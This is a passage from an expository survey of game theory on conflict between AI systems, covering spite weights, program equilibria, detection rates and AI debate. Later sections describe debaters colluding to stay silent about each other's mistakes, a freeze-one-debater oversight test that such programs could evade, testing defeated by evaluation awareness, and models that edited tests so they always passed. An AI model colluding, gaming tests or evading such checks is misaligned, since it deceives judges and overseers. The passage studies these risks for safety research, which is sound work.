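In terms of the spite coefficient $\beta = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, the width of the range is $(1 - \beta_A - \beta_B)(c_A + c_B)$. Increasing either side's coefficient by $\delta$ therefore removes a fraction $\delta$ of the original range.

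If A is spiteful and B is selfish, the width is $(c_A+c_B)/(1+\alpha_A)$, which is positive for any finite weight $\alpha_A$. With costs of 0.1 each, the width is 0.1 at a weight of 1, 0.02 at a weight of 9 and 0.002 at a weight of 99. The range shrinks to a single point, $x = p + c_B$, only if A is purely spiteful. At that point B gets what it would get by fighting, so A has no reason to prefer peace.

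This assumes that B has enough to give. Suppose A would win 95% of the time and war costs each side 0.1. B then expects −0.05 from war but gets at least 0 from any peaceful division. If A's spite weight is above 3, A would rather fight than take the whole territory in peace. B could still secure peace by also offering something from outside the dispute, such as money.

Even if war costs one side nothing, there is still a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, because peace saves the other side's costs. Fearon allows that a state might enjoy fighting, as a "consumption good". If neither side values harming the other, that enjoyment would have to be worth at least as much as both sides' costs combined to rule out every deal. Optimists think it unlikely that conflict would cost an advanced AI system nothing by its own standards. Even an easy war uses up resources that the winner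 could have spent on something else.

### Why the sides may still miss the peaceful equilibrium

The theorems show that peaceful equilibria exist, but not that the sides will choose one. In the \$100 dispute between selfish sides, programs can sustain any split between \$30 and \$70, and each side prefers a different one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that with so many equilibria, the sides need a high degree of coordination. They compare the problem to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the buyer and seller could probably settle on a contract by talking beforehand, even if nothing they said were binding.

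Two sides may be less cooperative when each can gain by committing first. Suppose both submit programs that fight unless they get \$70. The programs read each other perfectly, detect incompatible demands, and fight, which leaves each side with \$30. A side that switched to a program that gave in would still get \$30, so neither gains by switching alone, and this war is a program equilibrium too.

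More modest demands can clash if the sides commit before they have seen each other's programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may commit before either finds out. In the \$100 dispute, each would get \$30 from war, although each would have accepted \$40 if it had seen the other's demand in time. Full transparency afterwards doesn't help, because neither side can change its program.

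Such clashes can also occur between well-intentioned agents. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two artificial general intelligences each modify themselves to punish bullies, but define bullying by different theories of fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

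The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose A values its share of a resource in direct proportion to its size, B values its own share at the square root of its size, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives A 66.7% of the resource, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 61.8%. If A insists on the Nash split and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, they fight over about 5% of the resource, each believing that the other is making the unfair demand. Goldstein raises a similar worry that AI and humanity may lack focal points, which are obvious similarities that help opponents settle on the same limits.

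Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem themselves. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum essay about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that each side wait to simulate the other until after making its own commitment. In April 2025 its author added that the argument might have a fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster.

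A more developed remedy reduces the harm done when demands clash, since some clashes will still happen. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes renegotiation programs, which first compute what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies. If both programs propose the same outcome that is better for both, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original strategies. For example, two sides with incompatible demands could agree to honour the result of a simulated war, without lowering their demands or agreeing on what is fair. In the \$100 dispute, each would have an even chance of the whole sum without paying \$20 to fight, so each side's expected payoff would be \$50 instead of \$30.

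According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, such programs can ensure that no side does worse than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. If both demand \$60, each would get at least \$40. The existing proof that each side would choose to take part assumes that both commit at the same time and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that a side which refuses to renegotiate won't bargain harder against one that is willing. But if clashes become less harmful, both sides may be tempted to demand more. They may also insist on different ways to renegotiate, which would bring back the bargaining problem the programs were meant to solve.

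## The view that spite defeats transparency long before interests are exactly opposed

The theorems behind the optimistic view assume that programs read each other without error. Real inspection misses things, and on a more pessimistic view, spite makes those misses enough to defeat transparency well before the product of the two spite weights reaches 1. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, distinguish two ways artificial general intelligences might end up fighting. They might fight even though all of them would prefer some other outcome, or fighting might leave them no worse off by their own standards. Spite leads most directly to the second. Clifton and colleagues argue that it also worsens every other cause of conflict, so it does harm even when both sides still prefer peace.

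Private information is one such cause. In Fearon's \$100 dispute, each side has an even chance of winning, and war costs each \$20. If both sides overestimate their chances by the same amount, each percentage point of overconfidence adds \$1 to the least that each will accept. Selfish sides can each be overconfident by up to 20 points and still find a division that both accept. Spite narrows the bargaining range, so this limit falls to 6.7 points at spite weights of 0.5 and to about 1 point at 0.9.

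### How reliable reading has to be

Spite also makes it harder to enforce an agreement. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let both players have a spite weight of $\alpha$. They submit programs that cooperate with each other, and then one player switches to a program that always defects. Suppose the other player's program detects the switch with probability $d$ and defects in return, but otherwise cooperates as before. The deviator's expected payoff, counting spite, is

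$$(1-d)\cdot 5 + d\,(1-\alpha) \;=\; 5 - d\,(4+\alpha).$$

Keeping to the agreement is worth $3 - 3\alpha$, so cooperation holds only if

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2+3\alpha}{4+\alpha}.$$

| Both spite weights | Gain from an undetected switch | Loss from a detected switch | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| **0.5** | 3.5 | 1 | 78% |
| **0.9** | 4.7 | 0.2 | 96% |
| **1** | 5 | 0 | 100% |

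An undetected switch gives the deviator 2 more and the other player 3 less. A selfish deviator counts only the 2, but a spiteful one also values the other player's loss, with weight $\alpha$, so the temptation is $2 + 3\alpha$. A deviator who is caught loses the gain from mutual cooperation, which spite reduces to $2(1-\alpha)$. When $\alpha = 0.9$, the temptation is more than 23 times the loss from being caught.

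The same formula gives the highest weight on spite at which cooperation is still possible for a given detection rate. A program that detects 60% of switches supports cooperation only up to a weight of about 0.17. One that detects 90% supports it up to 0.76, and one that detects 99% supports it up to 0.975, which is close to exact opposition. Whether cooperation fails long before interests are exactly opposed therefore depends on how reliably the program detects switches.

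The pattern doesn't depend much on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, selfish players need a detection rate of 33%, but players with weights of 0.9 still need 95%. False alarms matter less than misses. If each program also punishes a loyal partner by mistake one time in ten, the required detection rate rises from 50% to 53% for selfish players, but by only about 0.2 percentage points for players with weights of 0.9.

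### A program that reads by simulation

Some programs miss deviations by design. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a two-step program of this kind in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) as a more robust alternative to comparing source code.

1. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and copies the result.

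If both players submit this program, each run starts another with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the chain contains $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average. The last run cooperates, and all the others copy it. The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

A program that always defects gets away with it whenever the simulating program cooperates without looking, so the detection rate is $1-\varepsilon$. By the earlier formula, deterring such a program requires

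$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{2-2\alpha}{4+\alpha}.$$

The average chain must therefore contain at least 2 runs without spite, 4.5 at weights of 0.5 and about 25 at 0.9.

These chains are still too short to deter a program that defects at random. The simulating program responds only to a trial run, and a randomising program may cooperate in the trial and then defect in the real game. With selfish players and $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$, if one program tosses a fair coin, its opponent cooperates three quarters of the time. The coin-tossing program then earns 3.125 on average, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

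Rare defection is the hardest to deter, because a real defection and one in the trial run almost never coincide. A real defection gains $2+3\alpha$. A defection in the trial run makes the simulating program defect against a player who is actually cooperating, which costs that player $3+2\alpha$. Rare defection therefore pays unless $(1-\varepsilon)(3+2\alpha) \ge 2+3\alpha$, or

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1-\alpha}{3+2\alpha}.$$

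This condition also deters every higher rate of defection.

| Both spite weights | Average chain that deters constant defection | Average chain that deters any deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 3 |
| **0.5** | 4.5 | 8 |
| **0.9** | 24.5 | 48 |

As the weights approach 1, the required chain grows without limit.

In some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, randomising gives the deviator no advantage. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does. Selfish players can use any $\varepsilon$ up to two thirds. Spite still lowers this limit, to 0.29 when the spite weight is 0.5 and to 0.05 when it is 0.9.

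### Outcomes that simulation cannot reach

In other games, no value of $\varepsilon$ is small enough, even without spite. Cooper and colleagues give a trust game as an example. Player 1 has \$3 and may keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to \$6. Player 2 may then keep everything or return \$4.

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps the money** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
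| **Player 1 sends the money** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

The guaranteed payoffs are 3 and 0, so Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 is fair. Cooper and colleagues tried to reach it with an improved simulating program. The program chooses its simulation depth at random, then responds to everything it observes at shallower levels. This approach fails because player 2 can submit a program that is greedy with a small probability $q$ and makes the same choice at every level of a simulation. Player 1 then detects greed with probability at most $q$. Each act of greed gains player 2 \$4, while being caught costs only \$2.

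Player 1 can solve the problem by running player 2's program twice with separate random draws and sending the money only if both runs are fair. If the program is only rarely greedy, the second run roughly doubles the chance of catching it, which is just enough to deter a selfish player 2.

Player 1 needs more test runs when player 2 is spiteful. If player 1 is selfish and player 2 has a spite weight of $\alpha$, player 2 gains $4+4\alpha$ by being greedy and loses $2-\alpha$ if caught. Player 1 therefore needs at least $(4+4\alpha)/(2-\alpha)$ test runs. The minimum is 2 runs without spite, 4 at a weight of 0.5 and 7 at 0.9.

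With three players, extra tests may not be enough. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates dividing 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10, but a lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium with 10 each, because no pirate can guarantee more than 9. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs cannot sustain this equilibrium if they learn about one another only by simulation and have separate sources of randomness.

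The proof is based on how deep each program's simulations go. A pirate can choose to defect only when its own simulations are deep, and only a pirate with even deeper simulations will observe that choice. To deter both pirates, pirate 2's simulations would usually have to be deeper than pirate 1's, and pirate 1's would usually have to be deeper still. This continues without end, so no pair of depth distributions deters both.

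The limit arises because each program draws its own random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show that if the programs share a sequence of random numbers, simulation can reach every feasible combination of payoffs in which each player gets more than their guaranteed payoff. Separate random numbers are also enough when each player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

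### Programs that learn only part of the other's code

Simulation gives a program partial information about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency more generally. In their model, both players choose from a known, finite set of programs. Each program receives a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program that the opponent might have submitted, and a rule called a transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. At one extreme, the belief identifies the opponent exactly, as in Tennenholtz's setting. At the other, every opponent produces the same belief, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

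The main theorem about this model concerns undetectable deviations. A player has these if, for any program they might submit and any belief it might receive, they could replace it with one that plays any action they like and looks the same to the opponent. If both players have such deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the equilibria of the original game without randomisation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

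Suppose that in some program equilibrium, player 1 could do better in the original game by changing its action while player 2's action stayed the same. Player 1 can then submit a program that plays the better action but looks the same as its original one. Player 2's program receives the same belief, so it plays the same action, and player 1 gains. The original programs were therefore not in equilibrium.

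Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as a practical example. If inspectors see only a program's behaviour on a set of test inputs, the player can change the program's behaviour on every other input without being noticed. Testing deters such changes only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when someone is testing them.

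Experiments between the two extremes used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a library of eight programs. One always cooperates and one always defects. Another works like FairBot, and its mirror image cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. The other four run the opponent against fixed test programs, such as the one that always cooperates, and respond to the results.

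For each set of conditions, Duclaux and colleagues calculated every equilibrium. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Mutual cooperation always occurs in the first, occurs 11 times in 18 in the second, and never occurs in the third. All 1,000 simulated populations started from random mixtures of the eight programs and ended in full cooperation.

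To vary transparency, they used beliefs that give more weight to programs resembling the one submitted. They measured resemblance by how often two programs act differently against the same opponents and, separately, by how many edits would turn one program's code structure into the other's. The transparency level is the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

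The programs also had a caution level. A program with a caution level of 0.8, for example, cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
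| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycle and cooperate about a fifth of the time. When programs are less cautious, signals based on code support cooperation at lower transparency than behavioural signals do. At caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9, the reverse is true.

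The outcomes of two pairings in the library depend on an unsolved problem about the length of mathematical proofs. The thresholds above assume one answer. Under the other answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperation also appears in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. The equilibria are also tested only against deviations to other programs in the library. A player who could write a new program might find one that looks enough like a cooperator to exploit a partially informed opponent.

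### What carries over to spiteful players

The players in these experiments are not spiteful, but some of the results apply to spiteful players too. The theorem on undetectable deviations holds for any payoffs, including those that include spite. If neither side can detect a change in the other's behaviour, transparency already has no benefit for spite to remove.

Cooperative equilibria in which each player submits a single program also survive equal spite weights below 1, at the same level of transparency. With a weight of $\alpha$, the four payoffs become $3+\alpha$, $2-2\alpha$, 0 and $-1-3\alpha$, which stay in the same order. Only the order matters here, because a given program always produces the same belief, so the opponent's program either always punishes a particular deviation or never does. The required detection rate rises with spite only if detection depends on chance. This limits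 the pessimistic view, although inspecting complicated systems probably does involve chance.

Mixtures of programs are more fragile. Under full transparency, selfish players can submit the program that always cooperates up to two thirds of the time and the FairBot-like program otherwise. A player who always defects would then earn 3 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2, which is no better than cooperating. With spite, exploiting a cooperator is worth $3+\alpha$ and mutual cooperation only $2-2\alpha$, so the share of unconditional cooperators cannot exceed

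$$\frac{2-2\alpha}{3+\alpha}.$$

That is 29% at weights of 0.5 and 5% at 0.9. The population results may change too, because they depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

The closest thing to spite in the experiments is a "troll" program that defects only against the FairBot-like program and cooperates with everything else, even the program that always defects. When Duclaux and colleagues added it and a second troll to the library, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. The troll helps unconditional defectors by cooperating with them and defecting against the program that keeps them in check.

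### Whether better reading can keep pace

Defenders of transparency can reply that moderate spite requires more accurate code reading, which may be achievable. Levine estimated, as described earlier, that the most common spite weight among people is 0.22, which requires a detection rate of 63%. If each check independently catches half of all deviations, one check is enough without spite, three are enough at a weight of 0.5, five at 0.9 and eight at 0.99. How accurately AI systems can read one another's code is an empirical question, but a mediocre reader that can check several times may be good enough.

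This reply assumes that the checks are independent. If a deviation is invisible to one kind of check, repeating that check won't reveal it. Five rounds of black-box testing are no better than one if the program can detect that all five are tests. More verification can offset more spite only if the sides have different kinds of checks, or a kind that deviations cannot evade.

Long simulations are less of an obstacle. An average of 48 runs takes little time if each run is short, and programs can often avoid most of them. Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, objects that two simulating programs waste time by calling each other repeatedly. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests a compiler that recognises the pattern and samples the length of the chain of calls directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the compiler could determine immediately that both programs will cooperate. For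 their more elaborate programs, Cooper and colleagues show that storing earlier results keeps the average running time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Without storage, the programs still finish, but their average running time can be infinite.

Proofs avoid the chain, and a player can adopt them without waiting for the other player to do so. Oesterheld shows that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot and similar programs. The simplest such program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead the other to cooperate. The proof is immediate against the simulating program, because that program either cooperates outright or copies what it sees. A proof also leaves no chance of a miss, so it can support cooperation at any equal weights below 1. But Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas simulation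 only requires running it.

If only one player is spiteful, an agreement that favors that player can lower the detection rate needed to sustain it. Suppose player 1 has a spite weight of 1 and player 2 is selfish. Full cooperation would require player 2's program to catch every deviation by player 1. Under the unequal agreement described earlier, in which player 1 defects a third of the time and player 2 always cooperates, player 2's program needs to catch only 67% of them, because player 1 already gets a third of what an undetected deviation would bring. Player 1's program needs to catch 62.5% of player 2's deviations.

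When both players are very spiteful, neither has much room to offer the other better terms. It may then be easier to reduce the spite than to improve how well the programs read each other. To reduce the risk of conflict between AI systems, Macé and colleagues propose making them less likely to be spiteful. Lowering both spite weights from 0.9 to 0.5 would let cooperation survive even if the programs missed 22% of deviations, rather than 4%.

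## The view that the setting decides how opposed AI systems are

On a third view, how opposed AI systems are depends mostly on how people train, rank and use them. Two systems can work against each other without either wishing the other harm. If a developer keeps whichever one scores higher, each benefits as much from lowering the other's score by a point as from raising its own by a point. If so, the people who design a contest also largely decide what the systems in it can gain by reading each other's code.

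### Relative scores

Suppose $n$ contestants have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and a judge rates each one by its own score minus the average of the others' scores:

$$r_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s_j.$$

With $n$ contestants, taking one point from a rival lowers the rivals' average by $1/(n-1)$ and raises the contestant's rating by the same amount. The contestant would therefore give up as much as $1/(n-1)$ of a point to do it, so its spite weight toward each rival is $1/(n-1)$, which is 1 with two contestants and 0.1 with eleven.

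The table applies these weights to two contestants playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last column uses the earlier formula for how often a program must detect a switch to defection.

| Contestants | Spite weight toward each rival | Each player's gain from mutual cooperation | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| **3** | 0.5 | 1 | 78% |
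| **5** | 0.25 | 1.5 | 65% |
| **11** | 0.1 | 1.8 | 56% |

With two contestants, relative scoring makes any game zero-sum. With eleven, a pair can cooperate almost as easily as two selfish players, but doing so lowers the other contestants' ratings, because the ratings always add up to zero. When two of the eleven cooperate instead of defecting, each gains 1.8 and each of the other nine loses 0.4. If all 55 pairs cooperate, every contestant gains 18 from its own ten games and loses 18 from the 45 games between others, so no rating changes, even though each pair still prefers cooperating to defecting.

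The size of the comparison group also explains why spite can evolve in the Morgan and Steiglitz model that Karev uses, but not in the standard one. A strategy in the standard model has to beat the average of a large population, and harming one opponent barely changes that average. In the Morgan and Steiglitz model, it has to outscore the opponents it meets, which gives a spite weight of 1.

### Tournaments

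Researchers often look for good strategies by running tournaments in which every entrant plays every other. Organisers usually rank the entrants and reward those at the top. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld argues that this encourages spite. Paying entrants in proportion to their points would avoid the problem, but it would reward people merely for entering, and organisers can't control how much prestige each entrant receives.

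Oesterheld imagines a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player occasionally gets the chance to remove 100 points from an opponent's score, without losing anything and without the opponent noticing. A player who wants only points has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high rank would do it even if it meant losing a few points. Under the average-based rating above, a contestant in a field of eleven would sacrifice up to 10 points to do it.

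Oesterheld notes that a ranked tournament with only two entrants is fully zero-sum. In a larger field, a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival, so harming it usually achieves less. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their games against each other are effectively zero-sum, however many others take part. Readable source code makes recognition easy, so in this case it could help a program identify which rival to harm.

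Oesterheld guesses that these incentives matter little in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that researchers have mostly run, because those games give players no way to hurt an opponent at little loss to themselves. More complex games are more likely to offer one.

His remedy is to split the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own group. An opponent's score then has no effect on the entrant's rank, so the entrant's spite weight toward every opponent falls to zero.

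The split makes the results less informative, because with 40 entrants each would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders might also undo it by running their own full tournament with the published programs, or by declaring the highest scorer across both groups the real winner. If entrants care about that title, they again have a reason to harm their opponents. Organisers could publish only the rankings, but then readers would not know whether second place was close to first.

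Competition between groups may even encourage cooperation. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, put language models into teams for a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament and found that combining rivalry between teams with repeated play raised cooperation.

### How training could make spite last

An incentive to harm rivals disappears when the contest ends, unless training has turned it into a goal. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could do this. The most direct is selection by relative performance. If developers keep only the highest-scoring agent, they are more likely to keep one that harms its rivals, and training may produce a system that pursues harm to rivals as an end in itself.

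Spite can also benefit a player by making its threats believable. In Fearon's \$100 dispute, a selfish side accepts any offer above \$30, but one with a spite weight of 0.5 holds out for \$43.33. If its opponent offers just enough to avoid war, the spiteful side gets \$13.33 more than a selfish one would. Macé and colleagues expect this effect in games like Chicken, where one player's boldness makes boldness less attractive to the other.

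The threat works only if the opponent knows about the spite. In the economic models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection doesn't favour caring about others' payoffs when nobody can observe such preferences. Readable code could therefore make spite more profitable. It can also replace spite, since a program can refuse anything below \$43.33 without any wish to harm the other side.

AI systems might also learn spite from people. A system that learns by imitating people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it may acquire a goal that fits this behaviour.

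The remaining possibility is that a useful tendency generalises badly. Human revenge probably evolved to deter attacks, but people in experiments also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. AI systems that learn to cooperate under threat of punishment could also come to punish too much. As long as everyone cooperates during training, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects one that is too harsh. The punishment in Tennenholtz's program also goes unused when everyone cooperates.

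Some evidence suggests that bad habits spread in this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that learned to cheat in faulty programming exercises, for example by editing tests so that they always passed. Some then behaved dishonestly and harmfully in settings unrelated to programming. This makes it more plausible that spite could spread from contests to other settings, although cheating on a test doesn't require wanting to hurt anyone.

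Most of the training changes that Macé and colleagues propose address one of these causes. Developers could select agents by absolute scores and reward them partly for benefiting others. In a two-agent contest with relative scoring, adding half of the rival's score to an agent's reward would lower the spite weight from 1 to 0.5. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it there. In the training data, they could replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, remove games like Chicken, and filter out examples of human spite.

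These changes might not work. Developers would have to tell spite from justified punishment, since a system that never punishes is easy to exploit. They would also have to influence goals early in training and hope that the influence lasts, and Macé and colleagues aren't confident that this is possible.

Less spiteful systems may also receive worse offers. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may not know what determines a system's preferences. That reason is weaker if the other agents can read the system's code. In the \$100 dispute, a system could lose the extra \$13.33 if the other side saw its spite weight fall from 0.5 to 0, unless it submitted a program that still refused low offers.

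### Rivals who share a danger

In contests outside games, the sides' interests are rarely exactly opposed, and people tend to overestimate how opposed they are. Macé and colleagues mention research on the "fixed-pie error", in which negotiators treat a deal as a fixed amount to divide even when both could gain. Even rivals for a fixed prize usually share at least an interest in avoiding a disaster that would hit them both.

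Suppose two players compete for a prize worth 10, and each can rush or be careful. They have equal chances of winning if they make the same choice, but a player who rushes alone wins 80% of the time. Each player who rushes adds 10 percentage points to the probability of an accident, in which both players lose 15 each. Each decision to rush therefore adds 1.5 to each player's expected loss from accidents.

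| | Player 2 is careful | Player 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is careful** | 5, 5 | 0.5, 6.5 |
| **Player 1 rushes** | 6.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

The accident makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma in which readable programs can raise both payoffs from 2 to 5. To do so, the programs need to catch only a third of switches from careful to rushing. Without the accident, the payoffs would add up to 10 in every cell, and the players would gain nothing by reading each other's programs.

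A smaller danger gives the players less reason to cooperate. If each decision to rush lowered both players' payoffs by only 0.1 on average, each would gain 0.2 if both were careful, and the programs would have to catch 94% of switches. Some common interest remains in almost any real contest, but it may be too small for programs that read each other's code imperfectly to use.

The risk of a shared accident gives the players a common interest only if each cares about its own loss. If a judge rates them by the difference between their payoffs, an accident that lowers both payoffs by 15 leaves their ratings unchanged, and their interests are exactly opposed again. Developers who want competing AI systems to avoid shared disasters therefore have to include each system's absolute losses in its rating.

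### Exact opposition by design

Competitors' common interests can also harm everyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that definitions of collusion usually assume competitors who could all gain at a third party's expense if they stopped competing. A designer who wants to prevent collusion may prefer two AI systems with no common interests.

The main example is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a human judge decides who wins. It is meant for answers too long or difficult for a person to check in full. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system writes a large change to a program and the other looks for mistakes. They narrow their disagreement until it depends on a single fact that the judge can check, such as which version of a software library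 is in use.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate as a zero-sum game. At the end, a verification procedure produces a number $V$ between −1 and 1, and one debater receives $V$ while the other receives $-V$. The result proved earlier implies that two such debaters cannot both gain by reading each other's programs, even in ways that make the judge worse off.

Suppose each debater has made a mistake that the other has noticed. If only one of them exposes the other's mistake, that debater wins. Otherwise, they draw.

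| | Debater 2 keeps silent | Debater 2 exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 keeps silent** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Debater 1 exposes the mistake** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each debater does better by exposing the opponent's mistake, whatever the opponent does. If both agreed to stay silent, each would get 0, the same as when both mistakes are exposed.

Suppose each debater also gets a small bonus $b$ if both answers look good to the judge, which happens only when both keep silent. The top left cell becomes $(b, b)$, and for any $b$ between 0 and 1 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with silence in place of cooperation. Debaters who cannot read each other's programs still expose the mistakes. If they can read them, both may submit a program that keeps silent only when the other program has the same text. This arrangement is stable if each program detects at least a fraction $1-b$ of betrayals,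 so a bonus of 0.05 requires a detection rate of at least 95%.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It can arise if the designers reward both debaters when both answers seem good, or penalise both when a debate is inconclusive. The forum essay *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues more broadly that debate depends on zero-sum rewards, so changes that seem helpful can break it.

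The problem remains even under a better debate protocol. Li and colleagues designed one in which honesty is a dominant strategy, so it is best for each debater whatever the other does. In their example, one debater, Alice, supports a claim by saying that two thirds of the published papers agree with it. If at most half do, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, can check one paper at random from her two thirds, with at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, Bob wins by showing that a single error could overturn her claim.

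Honesty is dominant here if the debaters care only about winning. Exposing mistakes was also dominant in the table above, even with the bonus, and defection is dominant in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But programs that read each other can still agree to play a strategy other than the dominant one.

### When debaters want more than the verdict

The bonus can also come from a goal that both debaters may have and that the verdict doesn't reward, such as avoiding further training or misleading the judge. They are especially likely to share such a goal if they are copies of one system, as proposed in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). Evenly matched debaters would have drawn anyway, so they lose nothing by agreeing to stay silent, and even a slight common goal can make the agreement attractive.

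*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows how much a slight common goal can matter even if debaters make no pact. In its model, several debaters know which of two possible answers to a question is correct. They answer in turn, each hearing the earlier answers. If they disagree, they present evidence and a human chooses between the answers. One debater, picked at random from those who gave the chosen answer, wins a prize of 1. Each debater also gains or loses a small amount if the human is right.

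Suppose the true answer is slightly easier to support, but all the debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong. With two debaters, whoever gives the true answer wins any disagreement, so both give it. With three, the majority wins. If the first two disagree, the third can win with either answer and has the same chance of the prize, so it follows its slight preference and gives the false answer. The first two foresee this, so all three give the false answer.

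Sornwanee proves that the same pattern holds for larger numbers of debaters, so under these conditions an even number all give the true answer and an odd number all give the false one. If the false answer is slightly easier to support and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right, the pattern reverses. With two debaters, competition for the prize therefore overrides their common goal, whether that goal is good or bad for the human. The protection this gives against a bad common goal assumes that the debaters choose their answers separately and cannot make a binding agreement.

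Buhl and colleagues recognise that debaters might deliberately pass up reward, for example by withholding a good counterargument they don't want humans to know about. Their safety case requires evidence that this isn't happening, and they write that nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One test they suggest is to freeze one debater and keep training the other. If the frozen debater had been keeping silent about mistakes, its opponent should learn to expose the frozen debater's mistakes, and the frozen debater's reward should fall.

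This test could miss debaters that read each other's code. In the table above, a frozen program might keep silent about mistakes with its original partner but expose them against any other program. When the opponent changes, both programs expose mistakes and the frozen program still draws, so its reward from the verdict stays at 0, as under the pact. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will need new ways to look inside the systems, and this example gives one reason why watching rewards may not be enough.

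Another approach is to look for a common goal in the debaters' joint behaviour. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as a single agent if the assumption that it rationally pursues one goal predicts its behaviour well. They tested the idea on simulated countries whose citizens vote on pollution levels. Under one voting rule, treating each country as a single agent reduced prediction error by 95% compared with a simple baseline. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the country, treating it as one agent made predictions worse. A similar comparison might show whether two debaters behave more like opponents or like one agent. But if their pact covered only rare mistakes, there would be little behaviour to learn from.

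### What exact opposition costs the judge

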